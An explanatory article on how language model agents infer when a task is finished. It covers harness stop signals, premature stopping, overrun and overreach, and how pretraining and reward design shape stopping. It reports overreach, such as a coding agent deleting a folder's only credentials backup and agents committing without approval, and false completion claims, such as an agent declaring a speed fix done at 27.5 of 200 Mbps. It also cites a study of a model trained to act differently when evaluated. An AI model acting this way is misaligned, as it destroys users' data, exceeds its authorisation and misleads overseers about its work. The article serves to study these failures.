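# How language model agents infer when a task is finished

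## What it means for an agent to finish

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell or a web browser, over many turns. The most familiar examples are coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read files, run commands and edit code in response to a user's request. After each tool result, the model either requests another action or ends the run. Users seldom say exactly where the work should end, so the model has to infer this from the request and from what it learned in training about finished work.

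That training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the objective as maximising $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. The formula has no term for tasks, tools or users. Supervised fine-tuning then applies much the same objective to curated pairs of instructions and responses, which teaches the model to answer a request instead of continuing it, as a purely pretrained model might.

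In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Yang and colleagues describe each output as an episode. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the episode lasts until the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. The reward is typically an outcome reward, which is zero until the end and depends on the final result, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. In classic reinforcement learning the environment usually determines when an episode is over, but a language model ends its own episodes, so training also affects their length.

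### One run, step by step

A trained model only outputs text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and determines when the loop ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt, and the model responds with either a tool call or a message for the user. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

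Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. The harness sends the model the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. On the first turn, the model outputs a call to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the second turn, the model asks to read the source file and its tests. On the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth output is plain text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Because this output contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and delivers the text to the user.

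A turn in this sense is one call to the model plus the tool calls that follow from it. (Bolin uses the word for the whole journey from the user's message to the reply, which is worth knowing when comparing documentation.)

The model sees the files only through this text. On each call it receives the full conversation so far, including all earlier tool calls and results, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the Copilot command-line agent. It therefore decides whether to stop or continue based on a growing transcript. If the transcript outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. If a user wrote "don't commit anything yet" in the first message, the model could lose that instruction halfway through a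 long run.

### Stop signals

A stop signal is whatever ends the run. The most basic one is the end-of-sequence token, which is the only one that matters when a chatbot answers a question. In an agent, the token ends only one output. The run above contains four outputs and ends only after the last, so the harness needs another rule to distinguish a final output from an intermediate one.

Most agent software takes that rule from the model's own output. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), which mainly tests how accurately models report their progress, also surveys where seventeen agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, get the signal to continue or stop. In thirteen, the loop reads something the model generated. Three compute the decision in their own code from structured state or a counter. Wang, Wang and Wu left the last, CrewAI, unclassified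 because it documents an iteration cap but no criterion for normal completion. They picked the frameworks by hand to cover the ecosystem, and defaults change, so the count shows a majority pattern within that set, not market share.

A model can signal that it has finished in several ways. Most commonly, the run ends at the model's first reply without a tool call, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent SDKs. Other frameworks provide a dedicated finish tool, which the model has to call to end the run. The tool is named `final_answer` in Hugging Face's smolagents and `finish` in the classic version of AutoGPT. A few harnesses search the model's text for a fixed phrase that means the task is done.

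A reply without a tool call can be a final answer, a status remark or, as Bolin notes, a follow-up question for the user, but the harness treats them all alike. For example, Wang and colleagues found that in the source code of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code defines as "completed the current task". The code has a separate status, STUCK, for runs that can't proceed. An agent that makes a passing remark mid-task and calls no tool is still recorded as finished. A finish tool avoids this confusion because an ordinary sentence no longer ends the run, though the model can still call the tool too early.

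Turn and budget limits end a run whether or not the work is done. Wang and colleagues label a hard limit "Backstop, not evidence of task completion", and Anthropic's example supports this. A cap of two turns would end that run before the edit, with three tests still failing, while a cap of three would end it after the tests had passed but before the final reply. The harness would return `error_max_turns` in both cases. Reaching a limit is therefore evidence of neither completion nor failure, and someone has to check the files. OpenAI's *Running agents* classes turn limits with runtime failures. It treats requests for human approval as pauses after which the same run should resume, so an inactive agent may just be waiting for approval.

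Developers need limits because the model may never signal that it is finished. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code for loops that can repeat costly steps without an effective bound. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of these across 47 projects. One confirmed loop keeps calling the model as long as the model requests web searches, and adds every result to the message history, with no cap or timeout. The loop has an exit, but the model's output controls it, so Hou and colleagues don't count it as a bound. They also found that a limit somewhere in the program isn't enough, because it may sit outside the loop that repeats.

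### Signal, claim, state and endpoint

Anthropic's example ends with one short message, and it is easy to read too much into it. Four separate things are in play:

- The stop signal is the absence of a tool call in the last reply. It ended the loop.
- The completion claim is the sentence about all three tests passing. It may be false.
- The actual state of the work is whatever is now on disk, and whether the tests really pass there.
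- The requested endpoint is the state of affairs at which the user wanted the work to stop.

GitHub separates the stop signal from the completion claim in its event log. The event `session.idle`, which GitHub calls mechanical, always fires when the loop ends. The event `session.task_complete` fires only if the model explicitly marks the task as done, which it may never do in ordinary chat. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without the completion event, the harness inserts a message in the user's name saying that the task isn't yet marked complete, and the loop restarts. GitHub suggests the completion event to developers who want to know when a coding task is done, but rightly describes it as only a best-effort signal, since it records the model's own judgment.

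An agent can declare a task finished too early or keep going after it is done. In one run that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a telecom support agent had to restore a customer's connection to at least 200 Mbps. The model called `done()` when the measured speed was only 27.5 Mbps, and the harness stopped. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite failure in *Done, But Not Sure*. They tested models in simulated houses with only first-person images and no confirmation that an action had worked. An agent told to turn on a lamp may turn it on and then keep wandering because it hasn't registered that the task is over.

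Chen and colleagues use two scores to separate doing a task from recognising that it is done. $W$ is 1 if the world satisfies the goal when the episode ends, and $B$ is 1 only if the agent has also filed a correct final report. Two of their models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but scored 37.1% and 17.4% on $B$. A benchmark that checks only the final state would rate these models about the same, although InternVL frequently ran out of steps without reporting anything. The tasks were very different from coding, and agents that can run tests get far more feedback than these did. Still, the gap shows that an agent can do the work without recognising that it is done.

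The requested endpoint is the hardest of the four to observe. A script can often check the state of the work, but the endpoint is what the user wanted, which they probably described only in part.

### Premature stopping, overrun and overreach

A little notation helps here. Number the agent's tool calls 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $t^*$ be the first step after which the world satisfies the request, with $t^* = \infty$ if that never happens, and let $T$ be the last step of the run. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the user authorised, whether in so many words or by implication. Then:

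- Premature stopping is $T < t^*$: the run ended before the request was satisfied.
- Overrun is any action at a step $t > t^*$: the request was satisfied and the agent kept working.
- Overreach is any action outside $A$, at whatever step it happens.

Overreach concerns permission rather than timing, unlike premature stopping and overrun, and an agent can commit it at any point. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a casual request to tidy a folder. The folder holds two junk files, two project files and an old backup, `.env.old`, which contains the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, destroying the credentials. Removing the junk satisfied the request, and if a single command deleted everything, the run also ended at the right moment ($T = t^*$). The run would therefore pass an evaluation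 that checks only whether the task succeeded, or one that checks only whether the agent stopped on time. *SNARE* (2026) likewise treats overeager behaviour as completing the stated task and also performing unauthorised actions.

Overrun without overreach is possible as well. An agent that runs a passing test suite three more times wastes money and offends nobody.

Qu and colleagues use a narrower definition of overreach than the one above. They count an action outside $A$ only if it changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones, such as stored keys or the shell history. This makes sense for a benchmark, which would otherwise fill up with trivial violations such as a stray look at an irrelevant file. The people who wrote each scenario also specified its $A$, whereas in ordinary use nobody writes $A$ down, and much of it is implicit.

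*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar terms in its catalogue of agent failures. It defines "premature termination" as stopping before the task is fully completed, and "termination miss" as continuing after completion. However, its tests for these categories examine the transcript, so a termination miss occurs only when the agent acts after giving its final answer. An agent that fixes a bug, rewrites two unrelated modules and then announces its answer would pass that test. If $t^*$ is defined by the state of the world, the same agent overran, because the task was complete once the bug was fixed.

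The notation is a simplification. In Anthropic's run the tool calls are a test run, two file reads, an edit and a second test run, so $T = 5$. The edit at step 4 made the tests pass, but neither the agent nor the user would know that without the second test run. The sensible reading is that the user wanted tests known to pass, so $t^* = 5$. A literal reading would give $t^* = 4$ and count the final test run as overrun. The definition also counts an agent as stopping prematurely if it finds it needs a password and stops to ask for it, though the user may have wanted exactly that. Premature stopping is therefore not always a mistake, but it is one when the agent could have gone on within $A$, and it is worse when a false completion claim hides it.

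### One failing test, five endpoints

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix one failing test. The agent could reasonably stop at any of five points. It could report the cause of the failure, or change the code until the test passes. It could then commit the change to the project's local version history, open a pull request asking colleagues to review and merge it, or go as far as publishing a release that delivers the fix to the software's users. For each endpoint, the table shows whether a run that ends just after the commit stopped too early, on time or too late.

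| Requested endpoint | The request is satisfied once | A run that ends after the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | the agent has given a correct explanation of the failure | overruns by the edit and the commit |
| Passing test | the test is known to pass | overruns by the commit |
| Commit | the fix is in the local history | ends on time |
| Pull request | colleagues have a change to review | stops prematurely |
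| Published release | users can install the fixed version | stops prematurely |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. Only what the user wanted differs, so nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether the agent stopped too early or too late.

The table leaves out $A$, where the stakes rise with each step. A diagnosis changes nothing. An edit changes the user's own copy of the code, and a local commit is easy to undo. A pull request takes up other people's attention, and a release reaches strangers who may install it before anyone can withdraw it. Going one step too far is a small nuisance near the top of the table and possibly an incident near the bottom. An unrequested commit is merely overrun if the user lets agents commit freely, but it is overreach if the team reserves commits for humans.

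Diagnosis is the right endpoint for a request to fix something if the failure exposes a choice that only the user can make, such as whether the test or the code describes the intended behaviour. It is also the natural endpoint if the user only asks why the test fails. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests whether agents take such questions as instructions to change the code.

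An agent can start the same way for all five endpoints, by running a test, reading the source file and looking for the cause. Someone who asks for a "fix" probably wants more than a diagnosis, but could mean any of the other four endpoints. Some teams have a written rule that specifies which one, but often there is none, and the model can then rely only on habits it learned in training.

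## What pretraining teaches a model about how work ends

Pretraining text contains two kinds of endings. Every document stops somewhere, so a model that predicts the next token also has to predict where the text ends. Many documents also describe how work ends, often with tests passing, someone committing the change, a colleague merging it and a release going out. Researchers have studied document endings in controlled experiments. Descriptions of how work ends matter more for agents, but the evidence on them is much weaker.

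### Where a text stops

Developers usually put an end-of-sequence token between documents in the training data. A model learns to produce that token only if the training objective scores it, as an experiment in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) shows. After a round of continued pretraining, a model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with strictly formatted answers, fell from 47.27% to 25.14%. The end tokens were in the right places, but the training code ignored the loss on them, so that round did not train the model to predict them. On questions with a fixed set of answers, when the model's output began with the correct answer, it kept writing afterward in 62.66% of cases. About 60% of these continuations began with the marker that opens a new web page in the training data.

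The team then restored the loss on end tokens and repeated the training with nothing else changed. The share of correct answers with surplus text fell to 0.31%, and the BBH score rose to 66.44%. On the fixed-answer questions, the model began with the correct answer about as often as before (69.31% against 69.25%), so the change taught it when to stop without making it better at answering the questions.

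In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), Newman, Hewitt and colleagues found evidence that models predict endings partly from length. They trained small recurrent networks on strings of nested brackets, with and without end tokens, then tested them on strings about ten times longer. Networks trained without end tokens scored 0.86 to 0.98 on closing the right bracket, while those trained with them scored 0.60 to 0.68. The hidden states of the second group were spread out by position in the string, which suggests that these networks had learned to track length in order to predict the end. Tracking length stopped working on strings longer than any they had seen. Leaving out end tokens helped less consistently in translation from German.

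Newer models show something similar. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to a model's hidden states, can estimate how many tokens remain in a response. When the model wrote "Wait" and began to retract something, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average, so the probe was detecting more than a fixed countdown. The models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, had already been instruction-tuned, so the signal may come partly from post-training (all training after pretraining).

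A model can also assign a sensible probability to stopping and still never stop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved this for several common ways of choosing tokens, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding runs forever if the end token always has some probability but is never the most likely. They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, and 37.91% of its greedy continuations hadn't ended after 500 tokens. When they sampled from the full distribution with smaller recurrent networks, every continuation ended within the length limit.

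None of this gives a model a notion of a finished task. In one example from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), a prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem. The base version of Gemma-3-12B, which has had only pretraining, responded with a remark about partial credit, as if continuing an exam sheet. Coding prompts that ended with a closing code fence, the marks that close a block of code, often got an empty response. This is probably because a closing fence often comes at the end of a document in the training data, so the text looked complete even though the request was unanswered.

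Small changes can make these document endings more like the endings of answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the base model Llama-2-7B with three hand-written rules. One raised the probability of the end token as the response grew, another penalised repetition, and a third shifted the probabilities of 15 words. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned version of the same model, up from 2.4% for the base model. Without the end-token rule it won 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. Much of what the base model lacked was therefore a tendency to stop after answering, rather than knowledge of how to answer.

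### What usually follows what

An agent's run has structure at the level of events as well as tokens. Models can learn the order of items in a sequence and continue from the middle. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers trained OPT and Pythia models to recall sets of documents in order, then supplied part of the answer. Given only the second document, the models continued with the third and fourth. Given the first and third, they continued with the fourth without returning to the second. They struggled only when given the last document followed by the first. Reciting documents is very different from running a software project, but an agent would need the same ability to continue a familiar sequence from whatever point a user's request starts at.

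Writing about software is full of such sequences. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes one for Anthropic's coding agent: Claude edits the code and runs checks, the user inspects the changes, someone stages them for a commit, Claude proposes a commit message, and the user approves. In the handbook's workflow, only a human takes the next step, which is pushing the commit to a shared server or opening a pull request. A model trained on this text could learn that a push follows a commit, or that an agent should stop before the push.

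The release hypothesis is that agents take "finished" to mean "released" because written accounts of projects tend to end that way. It combines the claim that accounts of software work usually continue through the merge, changelog and release to an announcement with the claim that agents treat the usual next event as what the user wants next.

A selection effect makes it plausible that most written accounts of software work end in a release, even if most of the work doesn't. People write release notes and announcements for software they publish, but they write much less about a fix on a private machine or a project they abandoned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 fixes end in a release. If people write about 90% of the released fixes and only 10% of the others, the corpus contains 27 accounts that end in a release and 7 that don't. A release would then come at the end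 of 79% of the accounts in the training data, although only 30% of the fixes were released.

Still, public text also contains forum threads that end as soon as the code works, tutorials that stop at a passing test, and bug reports that nobody closed. To find out whether releases outnumber these cases, someone could sample the passages in an open corpus that mention tests passing and record which event, if any, comes next.

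The hypothesis can hold even if most accounts never reach a release. Suppose five steps can follow a passing test (commit, merge, changelog, release, announcement), and each follows the one before it in 80% of accounts (again an invented number). Then only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of accounts reach the announcement. But an agent that always takes the most likely next step will reach it every time, because continuing is more likely than stopping at each point. This is the problem Welleck and colleagues found with end tokens, but with events instead of tokens. An agent that sampled its next step in proportion to the probabilities would instead stop at various points, as the accounts do.

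### Weighing the request against the prior

The request should be able to override these habits. Bayes' rule shows how strong its wording has to be. Take the failing test from the previous section, and suppose the agent has just made it pass. The user may want it to stop there, or to go on to a commit, a pull request or a release. Let $w$ be the wording of the request. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{stop}\mid w)}{P(\text{go on}\mid w)}=\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{go on})}\times\frac{P(w\mid\text{stop})}{P(w\mid\text{go on})}.$$

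The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which under the release hypothesis come from pretraining text. The second is the evidence from the wording, measured by how much more likely users are to phrase the request this way if they want the agent to stop than if they want it to continue.

All the numbers in the table are invented. The "chance" columns give the share of users wanting each endpoint who would write exactly those words.

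| Endpoint the user wants | Prior | Chance of "Fix the failing test" | Probability after reading it | Chance of "Fix the failing test and stop there" | Probability after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing test | 20% | 30% | 25.5% | 10% | 92.6% |
| Commit | 50% | 25% | 53.2% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Pull request | 20% | 20% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Published release | 10% | 10% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

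The prior odds that a user wants the agent to stop rather than commit are 1 to 4. Stopping becomes the better guess only if the request is more than four times as likely to come from a user who wants a stop as from one who wants a commit. The vague request "fix the failing test" is only about 1.4 times as likely, because people who want a commit also say it, so a commit remains the best guess. "Stop there" is 50 times as likely, which makes stopping the best guess by a wide margin.

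A strong enough prior against stopping would outweigh even the explicit instruction. If the prior probability of stopping were 1% instead of 20%, the same words would raise it to only about 34%. The agent would also have only the vague request to go on if the harness dropped "and stop there" when summarising a long transcript.

A language model doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but training it to predict text after many different requests should push it towards similar results. The calculation also leaves out how bad each possible mistake would be. An agent might sensibly stop once the test passes, even when the user probably wants a commit, because the user can ask for one afterwards.

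### Evidence from agents and assistants

Agents' work does often include the later steps. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 33,097 pull requests from coding agents, of which 41.5% changed documentation. When code and documentation changed in different commits, and the order was visible, the code came first in 82.5% of cases. This fits the sequence in the release hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because many users may have asked for the documentation, and code is hard to document before it exists.

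Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, come closer by counting files that nobody requested. On tasks that asked an agent to complete a function, between 0% and 10.33% of runs left an unrequested new file, depending on the agent and model. The figure for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 4.67%. Qwen-Coder-30B left extra files in 10.33% of runs in the OpenHands harness, 1.83% in Agno and none in smolagents. Pretraining can't explain that difference, because the model was the same in all three, but it could still supply a habit that only some harnesses bring out. The measure also doesn't distinguish a forgotten test script from an unwanted changelog.

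Developers' instructions to their agents offer a more indirect hint. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) quotes a rule against committing changes unless the user explicitly asks. A later version of the prompt, published by david-crespo in *Claude Code Default Git Instructions*, also tells the agent to ask if the user's wishes are unclear. A prompt in the code repositories of Dart, Google's programming language, tells a coding agent not to summarise its changes unless asked. In *Official Claude Prompting*, the newsletter writer prosperinai says that Claude Opus 4.5 tends to create extra files and add flexibility that the user didn't request. Developers presumably write some of these rules because agents kept doing the forbidden thing, and may write others as a precaution, but in either case the rules don't show where a habit came from.

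Prompts can also cause the behaviour. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code kept starting work without approval, and quotes a paragraph that the agent said was in its system prompt, which told it to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the original request. A local commit could easily fit that description, so an agent with such a prompt might commit because of its instructions rather than its pretraining. Prompts change quickly, too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, from July 2026, reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Differences between two generations of an agent may therefore come from their prompts as well as their training.

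There is better evidence that pretraining shapes assistants in general. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar and wrote about "our ancestors". In another, OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It is hard to see why a developer would reward either statement in post-training, but both are ordinary things for a human author to write.

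On this view, an agent might finish a task the way developers in its training text do. But one developer may write up every fix and ship it the same afternoon, while another does exactly what the client asked and sends the invoice. Pretraining text contains both, so the persona selection model makes it plausible that pretraining affects how an agent ends a task, but doesn't predict in which direction. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

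Two experiments give more direct evidence that descriptions of behaviour can change a model's behaviour without demonstrations. In one, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. In the other, researchers trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents which said that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. It then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Both experiments trained existing models on documents that described the assistant itself, so they don't show that ordinary project histories have the same effect.

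### The rival explanation

Post-training could have taught the same habits more directly. People who write demonstrations for a coding agent may finish each one with a commit and a tidy summary because that is how they work. If another model writes the demonstrations, the new model can copy how that model ends its work. Reinforcement learning may also strengthen these habits by rewarding the model for finishing.

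Post-training can undo a model's sense of where to stop writing. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of clinical dialogue, compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with one trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The preference-trained model gave the end token a consistently lower probability past the end of the reference answer, and it more often failed to develop a strong signal to stop. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites earlier work on image-captioning models that kept writing after they had covered everything relevant, because their fine-tuning data contained long captions. These results concern text rather than commits.

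The two explanations are also becoming harder to separate in existing models. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly including instruction data in pretraining. Public pull requests written by agents can also end up in the next pretraining corpus, so a model could learn in pretraining a habit that its predecessor acquired in post-training.

Separating the effects of pretraining and demonstrations would take an experiment that varies both. Researchers could train four copies of a model, one for each combination of two versions of the pretraining text and two versions of the demonstrations. In one version of the text, accounts of software work would continue to a release, and in the other the same accounts would stop once the tests pass. The demonstrations would differ in the same way. All four agents would then get the same harness and the same vague request to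 fix a failing test, in a sandbox where they can commit and publish.

If pretraining determines where agents stop, those trained on the release accounts should go further than the others, whichever demonstrations they saw. If post-training does, the stopping point should depend on the demonstrations and very little on the accounts. Both could matter. For example, the accounts might have an effect only when the demonstrations don't mention commits, so the researchers should also test copies whose demonstrations never mention version control.

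Pretraining four large models from scratch would be expensive. It would be cheaper to continue pretraining one open model and change only the accounts, as the end-token experiment changed only the loss. The researchers could then measure the probability of each next step after "tests pass", before and after post-training. They would have to keep the documents the same length in both versions, because cutting off the releases would otherwise also teach the model that documents end sooner.

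## What reinforcement learning rewards when a run ends

Reinforcement learning can also shape where an agent stops, because it makes high-scoring runs more likely, including the way they end. The simplest score for a coding agent is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this reward to train a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the code, and its run ends at the first reply without a tool call. The harness then grades the code with hidden tests that failed before the fix and existing tests that passed before and should still pass.

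### What the tests leave out

An agent asked to fix one failing test would score 1 whether it stopped after the fix, committed the change or opened a pull request. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't systematically favor any of these endings, and a habit of committing that came from pretraining or demonstrations can survive even if it never helps. The habit may still grow stronger or weaker by chance, because training reinforces everything the model did in a successful run, useful or not.

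Successful runs often contain extra work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 runs in which 18 models had solved their tasks, and found that the agents changed more lines than human developers. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, 61% of the extra lines were tests and 13% were documentation. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code. A reviewer might welcome the tests and object to the code, but a reward based only on whether the task was solved would give all of these runs the maximum score.

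Side effects outside the tests don't affect the reward either. Kim and colleagues' existing tests catch damage to the behaviour they cover, but they wouldn't detect a push to a shared server or the deletion of a credentials file that no test reads. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, argues that checks on the final state rarely capture everything a user wants. It recommends rewards that also cover how the agent worked and whether it can recover from mistakes.

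The reward also ignores the completion claim, since the tests grade the code and not the final message. A correct fix scores 1 even if the agent reports that it failed, and a broken fix scores 0 whether the agent admits the problem or announces success. Kim and colleagues found that when their agent failed late in a run, after about 80 steps, it had almost always acknowledged that its patch was incomplete and submitted it anyway. It got no reward for acknowledging this. Partial progress doesn't raise the score either. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) points out that an agent that reproduces a bug and finds the responsible module but runs out of time gets the same zero as one that browses unrelated files.

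Training can weaken a useful behaviour if the reward gives it too little credit. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes training an assistant that can call tools while the user is still speaking. When the reward undervalued these early calls, their rate on one type of question fell from 100% to 21%. A model retrained with the missing credit restored made them 61% of the time, at the same overall accuracy. This result concerns when an agent starts to act, not when it finishes.

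### Why persistence pays

When the reward depends only on the outcome, a run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, no matter how many turns it takes. Suppose an agent has a fix that is 70% likely to be right. If it stops, its average reward is 0.7. If another round of testing would raise the chance to 80%, continuing would raise the average reward to 0.8. The agent does better by continuing as long as more work is more likely to repair the fix than to break it.

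Discounting could change this. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards, so a final reward of 1 after $T$ steps is worth $\gamma^{T-1}$ at the start. With a factor of 0.99 per turn, success after 50 turns would be worth about 0.61. But Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to 1, which makes a late success worth as much as an early one.

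A reward based only on the outcome also favours guessing over admitting defeat, since even a poor guess sometimes passes. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trained tool-using agents partly on tasks they couldn't complete, where the right response was to try the available options and then stop. The reward had no positive term for doing this, so the researchers relied on explicit rules for recovering from errors and on exposure to such tasks. They don't treat the resulting behaviour as evidence that the reward taught agents when to give up.

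Continuing to work can also make a result worse. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) studied Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine. The model ran 523 searches on 200 questions, and before 143 of those searches it could already have answered correctly. The extra searching was merely wasteful on 60 questions, but on another 10 the model ended with a wrong answer when it could have answered correctly earlier.

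Some runs fail to stop for reasons other than the reward. Before doing any training of their own, Kim and colleagues ran the same 4-billion-parameter model in a harness with a dedicated finish action, and about 96% of its runs hit the turn limit. When they switched to a simpler harness with different tools, in which any reply without a tool call ends the run, the share of tasks it solved rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. A much larger model solved 66.5% in both harnesses, so the small model seems to have struggled with the first harness's interface.

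### The break-even confidence

A reward can also treat correct and incorrect stops differently. Let $p$ be the probability that the work is right, $b$ the bonus for stopping when it is, $c$ the penalty for stopping when it isn't, and $V$ the expected reward from continuing. Stopping is worth $pb-(1-p)c$ on average, so an agent that maximises its reward stops when

$$pb-(1-p)c>V, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>p^*=\frac{V+c}{b+c}.$$

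The threshold $p^*$ is the confidence at which stopping and continuing are worth the same. If $b=1$, $c=0$ and $V=0.6$, the threshold is 60%, so an agent that is 70% sure of its fix should stop. Adding a penalty of $c=1$ while holding $V$ fixed raises the threshold to 80%. Stopping is now worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$, which is less than $V$, so the same agent should continue.

If the only alternative to answering is to abstain for zero reward, then $V=0$ and the threshold is $c/(b+c)$. Researchers use this version to train models to say when they don't know. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that any fixed penalty gives a model only one threshold, so some teams train a separate model for each level of caution.

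Whether an agent should stop depends on what it could gain by continuing as well as on its confidence. If two agents are both 70% sure of a fix but only one has a test suite left to run, that agent has more reason to continue. *OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that stopping a chain of reasoning at the best fixed confidence threshold can perform arbitrarily worse than comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing, even if the model knows exactly how likely its current answer is to be right.

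$V$ also depends on $b$ and $c$, because an agent that continues now will usually stop later and face the same bonus and penalty. Suppose one more round of checking costs $k$, repairs wrong work with probability $q$ and breaks correct work with probability $d$. It changes the chance of being right by $(1-p)q-pd$. The round is worthwhile only if that change, multiplied by the stakes $b+c$, exceeds $k$. The break-even confidence is then

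$$p^*=\frac{q-k/(b+c)}{q+d}.$$

The table applies this formula, with invented numbers, to an agent that starts out 70% sure its fix is correct. Each round repairs 40% of wrong fixes and breaks 2% of correct ones, so the agent's confidence rises to 80.6% after one round, 86.7% after two and 90.3% after three.

| Reward | Break-even confidence | Extra rounds before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct stop, rounds are free | 95.2% | continues to the turn limit |
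| 1 for a correct stop, each round costs 0.05 | 83.3% | 2 |
| the same, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong stop | 89.3% | 3 |
| 2 for a correct stop, no penalty, each round costs 0.05 | 89.3% | 3 |
| 1 for a correct stop, each round costs 0.15 | 59.5% | 0 |

When extra rounds carry no penalty, the agent's confidence approaches 95.2% but never reaches it, so only the turn limit ends the run. Doubling the reward for a correct stop has the same effect as adding a penalty for a wrong one. Both widen the gap in reward between a correct stop and a wrong one, which makes another check more worthwhile. A bonus that the agent can lose by continuing makes another check less worthwhile.

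### Changing the price of a stop

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a bonus on a model that edits its own images. The model generates an image from a request such as "four giraffes", inspects it, and then outputs either DONE or EDIT with an instruction. The run ends automatically after the third edit. During training, a separate program checks whether each image satisfies the request.

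The original reward subtracts 0.5 for a DONE on an incorrect image and adds nothing for a DONE on a correct one beyond the usual image-quality score. If we count only DONE's effect on the score, then $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $V=0$, and the break-even confidence is $0.5/0.5=1.0$. Stopping early could therefore only lower the score, and the trained model used all three edits every time.

The researchers then trained a second version from the same starting model, with the same prompts and random seed. They added a bonus for declaring DONE on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. They report that this lowered the break-even confidence from 1.0 to 0.5. After 500 training updates, the new version failed 116 times, and in 112 of those cases it had declared an incorrect image done. Its final accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the original version after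 the same amount of training.

The reported threshold of 0.5 is hard to reproduce exactly, partly because the appendix describing the experiment doesn't give the size of the bonus. A bonus of 0.5 would give that threshold if $V=0$, since $0.5/(0.5+0.5)=0.5$. But the new penalty makes $V$ negative, because the agent loses 0.5 whenever it edits an image that is already correct. Setting $V=-0.5p$ gives a threshold of $0.5/(1+b)$, which is about 0.33 when the bonus $b$ is 0.5. This calculation also omits the chance that an edit repairs a wrong image, which would raise the threshold. The direction of the change is clear, but the figure of 0.5 is best read as an approximation.

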